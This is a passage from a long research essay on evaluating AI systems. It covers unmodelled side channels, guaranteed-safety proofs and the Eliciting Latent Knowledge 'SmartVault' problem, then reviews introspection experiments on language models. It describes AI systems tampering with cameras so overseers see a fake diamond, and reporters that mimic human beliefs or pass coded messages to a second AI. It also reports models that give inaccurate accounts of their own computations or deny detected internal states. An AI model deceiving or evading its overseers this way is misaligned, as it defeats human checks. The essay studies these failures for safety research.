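If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, but that minimum falls to about 37% for 10,000 steps. Engineers have no measurements for estimating *ε* when nobody has thought of the channel, so the guarantee depends partly on a guess.

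Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose the most serious dangers, and that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world should be possible too. This is a reasonable answer for dangers that depend on planning, but it works less well for unmodelled channels, because a system can use a channel without understanding it, as Layzell's circuits did when they picked up radio signals without a model of anything.

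They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumptions differ. A field trial relies on future use resembling the trial, but it can include a channel nobody has identified. A proof can cover situations that have never occurred, but it relies on the model including every channel that matters.

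How much the model needs to include depends on what engineers want to prove. Dickson argues that a guarantee against harmful DNA would require simulating the human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the necessary biology is about a thousand years away. But a reader replying to Dickson objects that the actual proposals aim to answer narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. Answering that requires a model of the machine and a list of pathogens, which is far more realistic, though the guarantee wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list.

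Supporters of guaranteed safety expect AI to greatly reduce the work of producing proofs. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling physics or measuring the state of the world. Recent progress by AI in mathematics therefore does little to settle the dispute. The work on timing is more relevant, because researchers can now plausibly include a physical effect that the seL4 model had left out. But that work took years and concerned one known channel in one kind of machine.

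### Differences between the test and real use

Even a sandbox that closed every channel would not directly show the evaluator how the system will behave in use, when some of those channels will be open, and that is usually what she wants to know. Lampson accepted that a program which works when free might not work under confinement. A program can also work under confinement but not when free, so good behaviour inside the sandbox may depend on the sandbox.

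Some channels exist only once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. This is good evidence that the car rarely fails on similar roads, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. When the cars were new, their reputation had too little influence on other drivers to matter, so the original test could not have measured that influence.

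Other channels exist only in the test, such as the path through Layzell's oscilloscope or the explicit signs of a test in the prompts given to Santos-Grueiro's model. Simulators have both problems, as the work on evolved circuits showed. Smith argues that a simulation tests a program against a model rather than the world. If the designers of the 1960 warning system had tested it on simulated radar signals, they would probably have left the moon out of the simulator too.

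Separating the test from real use can fail too. Smith describes an operator who mounted, on an American military computer, a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack. By chance, that computer automatically took over when the main one had a problem, and people briefly mistook the simulated attack for a real one.

An evaluator can avoid some of these differences by leaving the system in the same sandbox after testing. This could suit a program that only analyses files and returns a report, but a self-driving car has to go out on the road. For such a system, she can open one channel at a time and check whether its behaviour changes, which shows whether the earlier results depended on that channel being closed. But she can only do this for channels she knows about, and moving the system to a new building or giving it to new users may open others at the same time.

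## Why do human judges not close the gap?

Careful people can miss a channel that the evaluator hasn't listed. The commission that examined the horse Hans in Berlin relied on careful observation and missed the movements of the questioner's head. If an AI system predicts the effects of its own actions, it may already represent what its judges can't see, and the evaluator could instead try to train it to report this to them.

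Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, looked for a way to do this that would work for any system, however capable. They considered a series of increasingly ambitious proposals and found a way each could fail.

### The SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and devices for stopping robbers. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but operating all the devices is too complicated for them, so an AI system does it.

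The main part of this system is the *predictor*, a trained model that takes the recent video and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera would probably show next. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

People can judge a video without understanding the actions that led to it. But a video can appear to show a safe diamond because the system replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to deceive people, because it searches for videos that people will like, and tampering is one way to produce them.

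Christiano and colleagues recommend installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A guard who visits the vault is also a kind of sensor, and a sufficiently capable system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes using what the predictor has already worked out, by training a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, its calculation must reflect the tampering somehow.

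A reporter can only help with facts that the predictor represents. It would have found nothing to read in Layzell's radio circuits.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

The simplest way to train the reporter is with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, and people watch the video and the actions and label only the cases they fully understand. The developers hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

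To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as the position of a diamond or the voltage on a wire, with arrows showing which variables directly depend on which. It also specifies how likely each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables it depends on, so anyone who observes some variables can calculate probabilities for the rest.

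The two nets may describe the same room in different terms. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter, called the *direct translator*, would search the points for the diamond and convert its position into the human terms.

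Another possible reporter ignores most of the predictor's calculation. It takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. This is the *human simulator*. If *z* is everything the predictor has worked out, *v* is the video and *a* is the action sequence, then:

direct translator's answer = *T*(*z*)

human simulator's answer = *H*(*v*, *a*)

Here *T* converts the predictor's terms into human ones, and *H* is human reasoning. In every easy case, people can tell what happened from *v* and *a*, so both reporters match the label. Like an evaluator comparing two mechanisms with identical scores, the developers can't tell the reporters apart, and more easy cases won't help.

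Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong in predictable ways. A human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right matches only 9,900, so training would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are perfect, since the problem is hard even then.

### Labels from someone who knows the plan

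People could label harder cases if they knew more than an observer does. One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to fake the video. An observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows the video is fake and labels the case "no diamond". A reporter that simulates the observer gets this wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the new labels rule out a simple human simulator.

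A reporter could still simulate a more thorough person, one who patiently checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would find weakness 9 and give the right answer using only concepts that people already have. The operator might occasionally find a trick that fools the predictor too, but then the direct translator would also be wrong.

### A fact about transistors

An AI system might also find an attack that no human operator could have planned. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, physical principles that people don't understand can cause transistors to corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless to people, and the attack exploits this. If that memory holds the camera's video, the screen could show a diamond that is no longer there.

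The predictor has learned about this effect from its training data, so it forecasts the false video correctly. The reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

| Case | Direct translator | Simulator of an ordinary observer | Simulator of the most thorough human reasoning | Label available for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
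| Obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft using a trick the operator knows | No | Yes | No | No, from the operator |
| Theft using the transistor effect | No | Yes | Yes | No correct label |

Only the transistor case separates the direct translator from the thorough simulator, and nobody can label it correctly. Careful people who looked at the video and the actions would say the diamond was still there, and training on that label would reward the thorough simulator. An operator could produce the case only by accident, and would not expect the diamond to be gone.

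The judges have no concept of the channel that made the video false, but they understand what it means for the diamond to be missing. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer only ordinary questions like this one truthfully, without having to explain the transistors, and they call this goal narrow elicitation.

The effect has to be unknown to humans, not just one that people forgot to check. The stray capacitance suspected in Thompson's tone discriminator wouldn't qualify, because a thorough enough simulation of human reasoning might identify it.

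### Teaching the judges

If the judges' ignorance is the problem, they could learn more with AI assistants that help them propose hypotheses, run experiments and understand the results. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such assistants would be honest, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they are. Once people understood the transistor effect, an operator could use it on purpose and label the result. A reporter that simulated people's earlier knowledge would then get that case wrong.

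The objection to this proposal is the amount of computation it might require. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This procedure does not require the result to make sense to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second system might take far more computation.

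*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* aims for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to use the cheaper, less safe system. With a limited budget, people might never discover the transistor effect. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people the developers could afford would then still miss the theft.

I think this is the weakest of the counterexamples to better labels, because it depends on a guess about how many resources different ways of learning need. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample would fail if someone showed that people with AI help can learn anything gradient descent can, using the same resources. They don't know of a convincing argument that people can.

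A more speculative proposal avoids the extra work of science by using gradient descent on the human net, which is people's model of the world. A computer searches for the changes to the net that would most improve people's predictions, and people then adopt the result. If the new net kept the variables for diamonds and robbers and added the behaviour of transistors, an operator could use it to stage the transistor attack and label it correctly.

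But the search selects mainly for good predictions, and the net that makes them may have no variable for diamonds. It might also keep the variable's name but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed. This is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts an AI uses to represent the world and those humans use. People would have an excellent model of the vault but not know how to find the diamond in it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning to map between the AI's model and the human one as the core difficulty.

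Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our whole universe, with a computer that can run it. People could watch the simulation alongside their own lives, and might recognise which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects much sooner than they could have discovered the rules themselves. But to train a reporter, developers would need a test of whether a correspondence is correct that works for any net the search might produce. Without one, they must again choose a reporter by its answers, and may get another human simulator.

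### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could try to favour the direct translator in some other way. They could choose the reporter that minimises

errors on labelled questions + *λ* × penalty

where *λ* controls how much the penalty matters. If both reporters make the same number of errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary gets longer as the two sets of concepts move further apart. If the predictor describes the room in terms of physical fields, the dictionary has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to people and diamonds.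 The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason from the video each time. But searching a huge net for the answer also takes computation, and simulating a person may take less if the training cases are fairly easy to reason about. They couldn't rule out that someone might find training cases hard enough that answering honestly would take less computation than simulating a person.

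Another proposal is to reward a reporter for answering before the predictor has finished its calculation. The direct translator should be able to answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, whereas the human simulator has to wait for the finished video. However, a robber might disable the camera first and then decide whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe would then be settled before what actually happens, so the human simulator could answer sooner than the direct translator.

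In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal generally won a prize if it got past all the counterexamples published so far. The center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions.

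One winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond, and do it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so people can't see it happen. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts alike because they are almost the same, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "no diamond" to "diamond". However, the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. A small change in its internal state could then make the direct translator switch abruptly too.

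The most common winning idea was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. True answers should be useful, but a dishonest reporter could use its answers as a code. For example, it could pass hidden information to the second AI through its answers to questions about the dark side of the moon, which people can't check from the video. Developers could leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but the Alignment Research Center points out that people may also be unable to tell from the video whether someone has tampered with the camera.

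These counterexamples show that the penalties don't guarantee an honest reporter. They are much weaker evidence that a penalty would fail on any particular system, because many of them assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Nobody has measured whether that is true of a large AI model.

### What perfect feedback can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result about training on feedback. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. They suppose that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training may then produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would give.

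For example, an engineer might train a system to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if she labels every training example correctly, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what she would say about it. These predictions would differ only on code with faults too subtle for her to notice.

The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict. Every system that performs as well as possible must then reproduce those mistakes, so none of them is honest. Real systems don't perform perfectly and might fail to learn some of the mistakes.

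The proof assumes that the system and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, so the problem can arise without any ontology mismatch. But it shows only that training *may* produce the wrong system. When several systems perform equally well, real training methods tend to find the simpler ones first, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the honest system is simpler. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the system.

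### How likely is the bad case?

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's AI might fail soon after AI becomes more capable than people, leaving little time to develop another. The standard is sensible for seeking a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often the methods would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at about 50%.

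They also think it unlikely that an AI would understand physics in completely different terms from people. If one did, they expect people would have an unusually good chance of working out how the new physics produces familiar objects. They worry more about AI models that make good predictions using a tangle of rules and correlations that people have no words for. People can already recognise some of what goes on inside large language models, but not much of it.

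This reply doesn't make the transistor case unlikely, though, because the case doesn't need a deep mismatch. Someone could learn one new fact about transistors and keep all her other concepts. The probability of the case depends on how often AI systems will discover useful physical effects before people do, and how often those effects could falsify what people see.

Developers also may not need a reporter that can answer every question. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) speculates that detecting tampering could be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because several measurements are normally related in a consistent way and faked measurements may lack that structure.

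The most optimistic reply is that reporters will turn out to be honest without special effort. A language model has read a lot about diamonds and theft, so judging whether a diamond is missing may be simpler for it than predicting what a particular observer would believe. Christiano and colleagues accept that simple training on easy cases could work in practice. Unlike the worst-case argument, this claim can be tested to some extent.

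### Experiments beyond human labels

Researchers can't run the transistor case because they couldn't score the answers, so they choose questions whose answers they know, keep those answers out of training, and check afterwards whether the model gets them right. This shows whether honesty extends beyond the labels used in training, but it is weaker evidence about questions that nobody can label.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes 2023 work by Burns and others, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes but copied others. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models with hidden knowledge for testing such methods.

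*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used no human labels. Its method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where language models do much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers, while people's accuracy was estimated at 60%. So a model's answers aren't necessarily limited by its judges' ability.

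The same method did no better than guessing on a task where the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. There was no reason for the model to associate the sun with good poetry. The method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it should find the truth only if truth is one of them.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more prominent than correctness. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. In one test, they gave models a right and a wrong solution to each of many maths problems and added a distraction to one of the two at random, such as extra punctuation or a statement that some character agreed with the solution.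 In another, they asked models whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead.

No method did reliably well, and combining several helped only partly. The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, which matters because tampering would probably be rare. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent than truth, and a reporter that picked up human beliefs instead would be a human simulator.

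Other researchers have trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and so resemble a basic reporter. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to detect correct answers on one task often failed on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better results with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

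When the researchers trained a probe on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, it did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contained a general sign of truth, but the researchers needed labelled examples of the lies to find it, and nobody could supply such examples for the transistor attack.

Harris and colleagues tried something close to one of the prize competition proposals, which was to train a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, describe the evaluator each time, and then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had objected that a model given a description that never occurred in training might only guess what sort of data would accompany it, and that this guess needn't be the truth.

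In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* was the evaluator's "suggestibility". During training *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and some models received a description of it. At the end, the researchers told the models that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. These are averages over nine runs:

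| Description of the evaluator in training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Randomly mismatched | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions clearly helped on average, although the models in three of the nine runs failed to learn from them. But whenever *s* was below 1, the truthful answer already earned more reward than agreeing did. The models were therefore trained with evaluators who rewarded the truth, and only had to keep behaving the same way for a stricter one. An evaluator would have to know that the diamond was gone to reward a truthful answer about the transistor attack.

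## Can an AI system report its own mechanism truthfully?

The reporters in the SmartVault example answer questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still there. An evaluator could also ask a system about itself, and language models answer such questions fluently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one of these answers with what had happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, when they asked it to add 36 and 59.

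The model answered 95. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the model had apparently used a different one.

### How the model adds

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum must end in 5, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

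To trace these routes, the researchers examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. A single unit in the model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a second model to imitate the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept. The researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others as the model computed "95". To learn what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

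The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers checked their findings by intervening in the original model. For example, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. The year was 1995, the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

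This is good evidence that the last-digit step is real. It doesn't count against the school method, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The evidence for a separate estimate of size comes mainly from the graph, and graphs can miss parts of a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small part of the mechanism.

The model's explanation was partly right, since it did use the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the rest was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its internal numbers until it produced correct sums, but it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1.

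### Three requirements

A system can report its mechanism truthfully, other than by luck, only if three conditions hold. Information about the mechanism must reach whatever part of the system produces the report (*access*). The system must tend to state what it finds (*disposition*). And it must be possible to describe the mechanism in the listener's language (*expression*).

The model could have put its two routes for adding 36 and 59 into words by replying that the answer was roughly 92 and had to end in 5. It gave the usual textbook account instead, which doesn't show whether it lacked access to those routes or had access and didn't report them. Neither failure requires any intent to deceive.

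### Detecting an injected concept

An experimenter can test whether a model has access to its own states by changing a state and seeing whether the model's report changes too. Lindsey, who also led the addition study, later did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The causal condition matters because a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, may only be repeating its training. The influence must also be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

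Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered. The model succeeded if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

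Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the vector was added at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected vector, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions. So the model had some access to its own states, though 20% is low for the most favourable settings. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and did best overall, so newer models may do better.

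The results depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" and didn't explain the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus 4.1 had noticed the concept.

Some failures look more like a problem of disposition. In one case, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the reply, and Lindsey suggests that something like a habit of refusing may have kept the model from reporting what it had detected.

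In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts while the model read an earlier part of a conversation and later asked whether anything had been injected. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections. But when the researchers translated its intermediate activations into words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI models can introspect, it reported 39.9% of the injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. So the model had access to information about the injections even without the document, but denied them by default.

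Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a very similar prompt, scores detection and identification separately. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open-source models, which often detected that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

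Lindsey's tests with random vectors come closest to a failure of expression, because a random vector probably doesn't represent anything people have a word for. Opus 4.1 detected these vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength, and named ordinary things. Its answers in these trials and similar ones with reversed concept vectors included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Someone who read only the replies could not have distinguished them from correct ones.

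A report can also depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it, even though the experimenter had put the concept there. Injecting the concept after the forced reply didn't have this effect, so the model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations.

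### What a model can put into words

These experiments test a few chosen concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a general difference between the states a model can report and those it can't.

They started from the idea that a model can report a state if that state makes it more likely to say the corresponding word at some point. Let *h* be the model's activations at a middle layer and *h*final its activations at the last layer, which determine the next word. They calculated

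*J* = average of (change in *h*final ÷ small change in *h*)

over a thousand texts, including changes at later positions in each text. Averaging matters because it picks out states that generally dispose the model to say a word, rather than states that happen to produce it in one context. Each word in the model's vocabulary then has its own direction in the activations. The "J-space" is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for, usually 25 at most.

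In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the representation of soccer for that of rugby. They made the swap with the word directions, and also with ordinary concept vectors like Lindsey's, which they split into parts inside and outside the J-space.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
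|---|---|
| The word directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, yet the report depended almost entirely on it. When the researchers also stopped the remaining part from re-entering the J-space at later layers, its effect fell from 5% to zero.

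A model can use states outside its J-space without reporting them. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters are in each line. No numbers appeared in its J-space while it did this, but when researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and it answered 46. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the model's answer changed to 65, but the same replacement had no effect on where it broke lines.

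So a model can sometimes report a state outside the J-space, because the right question can bring that state into it. But an evaluator who doesn't know that the model counts characters has no reason to ask about the count. The model also reported only the result of its counting, not how it had counted. Most experiments on introspection test for reports of results, and a model could do well on them without being able to describe its mechanism.

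A system's report can also differ from what drives its behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a passage as Spanish. After researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish, so its writing relied on some other representation of the language. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

Some mechanisms show up in the J-space. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared there at successively later layers. An explanation based on those states could be fairly accurate. Flexible, multi-step reasoning generally seems to use the J-space, while routine processing often does not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares routine processing to the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture.

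The method probably makes some states look less reportable than they are, because it covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and a model might still describe others in a phrase. An unmodelled channel may have no word or phrase to describe it. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer uses the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch it.

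### Rewarding explanations

Developers could try to improve a model's explanations by training it on people's ratings. Suppose 90% of raters would accept the school account of 36 + 59, and 60% would accept the account with two routes. Both give the right answer, but the school account is familiar and people can check each step, while the other sounds like guesswork. Training on these ratings would favour the school account.

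A model rewarded for explanations that raters find plausible would learn to give them whichever method it used. The reward depends on the explanation and the rater, not on the mechanism, so nothing pushes the model towards accuracy. A model trained this way resembles the human simulator, which answers with whatever people would believe. The problem is worst for unfamiliar mechanisms, because raters are likely to find a true account of one implausible.

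To reward accuracy, developers need evidence about the mechanism that doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation is, and interventions can provide it. Suppose an experimenter makes the model treat the last digits of 36 and 59 as 1 and 2. If the model uses the school method, the last digits add to 3 with nothing to carry and the tens add to 8, so the answer should be 83. If it uses the two routes, the answer should still be near 92 but end in 3, so it should be 93. Developers could then reward the explanation that matches the result.

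In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models in roughly this way. In one task, they gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. In another, they gave it a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these results. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

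| Model giving the explanation | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it did change the answer in about half of cases. Training helped, and the model learned to explain itself better than the other model did.

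Li and colleagues attribute this to a model's privileged access to its own internals. But in a third task, describing what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the earlier Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar representations, so a close relative of a model may be able to explain it equally well. The trained copy is also no longer quite the same model as the one it describes.

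The training is limited by the quality of its evidence. In the third task, the descriptions treated as correct came from an automated method that makes mistakes. The trained models' descriptions were slightly better than these on one measure, so training can reduce random errors, but it is unlikely to correct systematic ones. If the method always misses a certain kind of route, a model that left that route out of its explanations would still get the highest score. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

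### The hardware beneath the activations

All the interventions described so far changed a model's input or activations, and none warmed the chip or changed its power supply. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note, when discussing consciousness, that their experiments concern the model's computation, not the hardware that carries it out. Any conclusion about hardware drawn from these results is therefore an inference that none of the experiments tested.

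The inference is that a model that reads only its own activations may have no information about the hardware beneath them. Let *A* be all the activations that go into a report, and let *U* be a condition of the hardware, such as its temperature. If the model produces its report from *A* alone, then

information in the report about *U* ≤ information in *A* about *U*

If *A* is the same whether the chip is warm or cool, the report can't depend on the temperature.

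This matters most for leaks, such as those through the timing channels that the seL4 proofs did not cover. The model's activations could be identical whether or not another program was picking up information through such a channel. The model might then sincerely report that it was sending nothing out, but its report would not be evidence that the channel was closed.

A physical effect that changes the model's answers must first change some of its activations, so it leaves a trace. To report the effect, the model would have to recognise that these activations were unusual and that the hardware had caused them. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 sometimes recognised an unusual state, but Lindsey had told it what might happen. In the "bread" experiment, models often mistook an outside influence for their own intention. A model affected by a faulty chip might make the same mistake.

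The tone discriminator that Thompson evolved is a useful test of this inference. As far as anyone knows, the circuit contained no representation of how it worked. It therefore failed the requirement of access, which made disposition and expression irrelevant. This shows that a system can perform a task very well without having any account of its mechanism to report. The comparison with language models is only partial, though, because they do represent some of their own states.

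The comparison is closer if the circuit has a reporter that reads the ones and zeros in all 100 cells, much as a language model might read its own activations. Those values apparently stayed constant during a pulse, so the reporter would read the same ones after 100 microseconds as after 400. Even an honest reporter with a rich language could not explain how the circuit measured the pulse. A sensor on the right part of the chip might help, but its designer would need to know where to put it.

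A language model can learn about hardware in other ways. Its training data includes text about processors, and with a clock and a thermometer it could experiment on the machine it runs on. But like an outside evaluator, it would find only what its instruments could detect.

Developers could test the inference by varying a chip's temperature, rewarding a model for reporting it correctly, and then testing the model on new trials without a thermometer or a clock. If the model did better than guessing, its activations must carry some information about the temperature, and the inference would be wrong for that condition.

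## How can anyone ask about a mechanism that no one has thought of?

Researchers could ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 how long a line of text was because they already knew that it tracked line lengths. If a system relies on something nobody has thought of, nobody can ask about it, even if the system would answer honestly and clearly.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave part of this problem unsolved. Their goal for an honest reporter, narrow elicitation, covers only questions that already make sense to the person asking and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was happening. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

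Christiano and colleagues think this may still be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. A more ambitious kind of elicitation would also warn people about influences they would object to if they understood them, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they studied could do this.

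### Asking whether the familiar story is true

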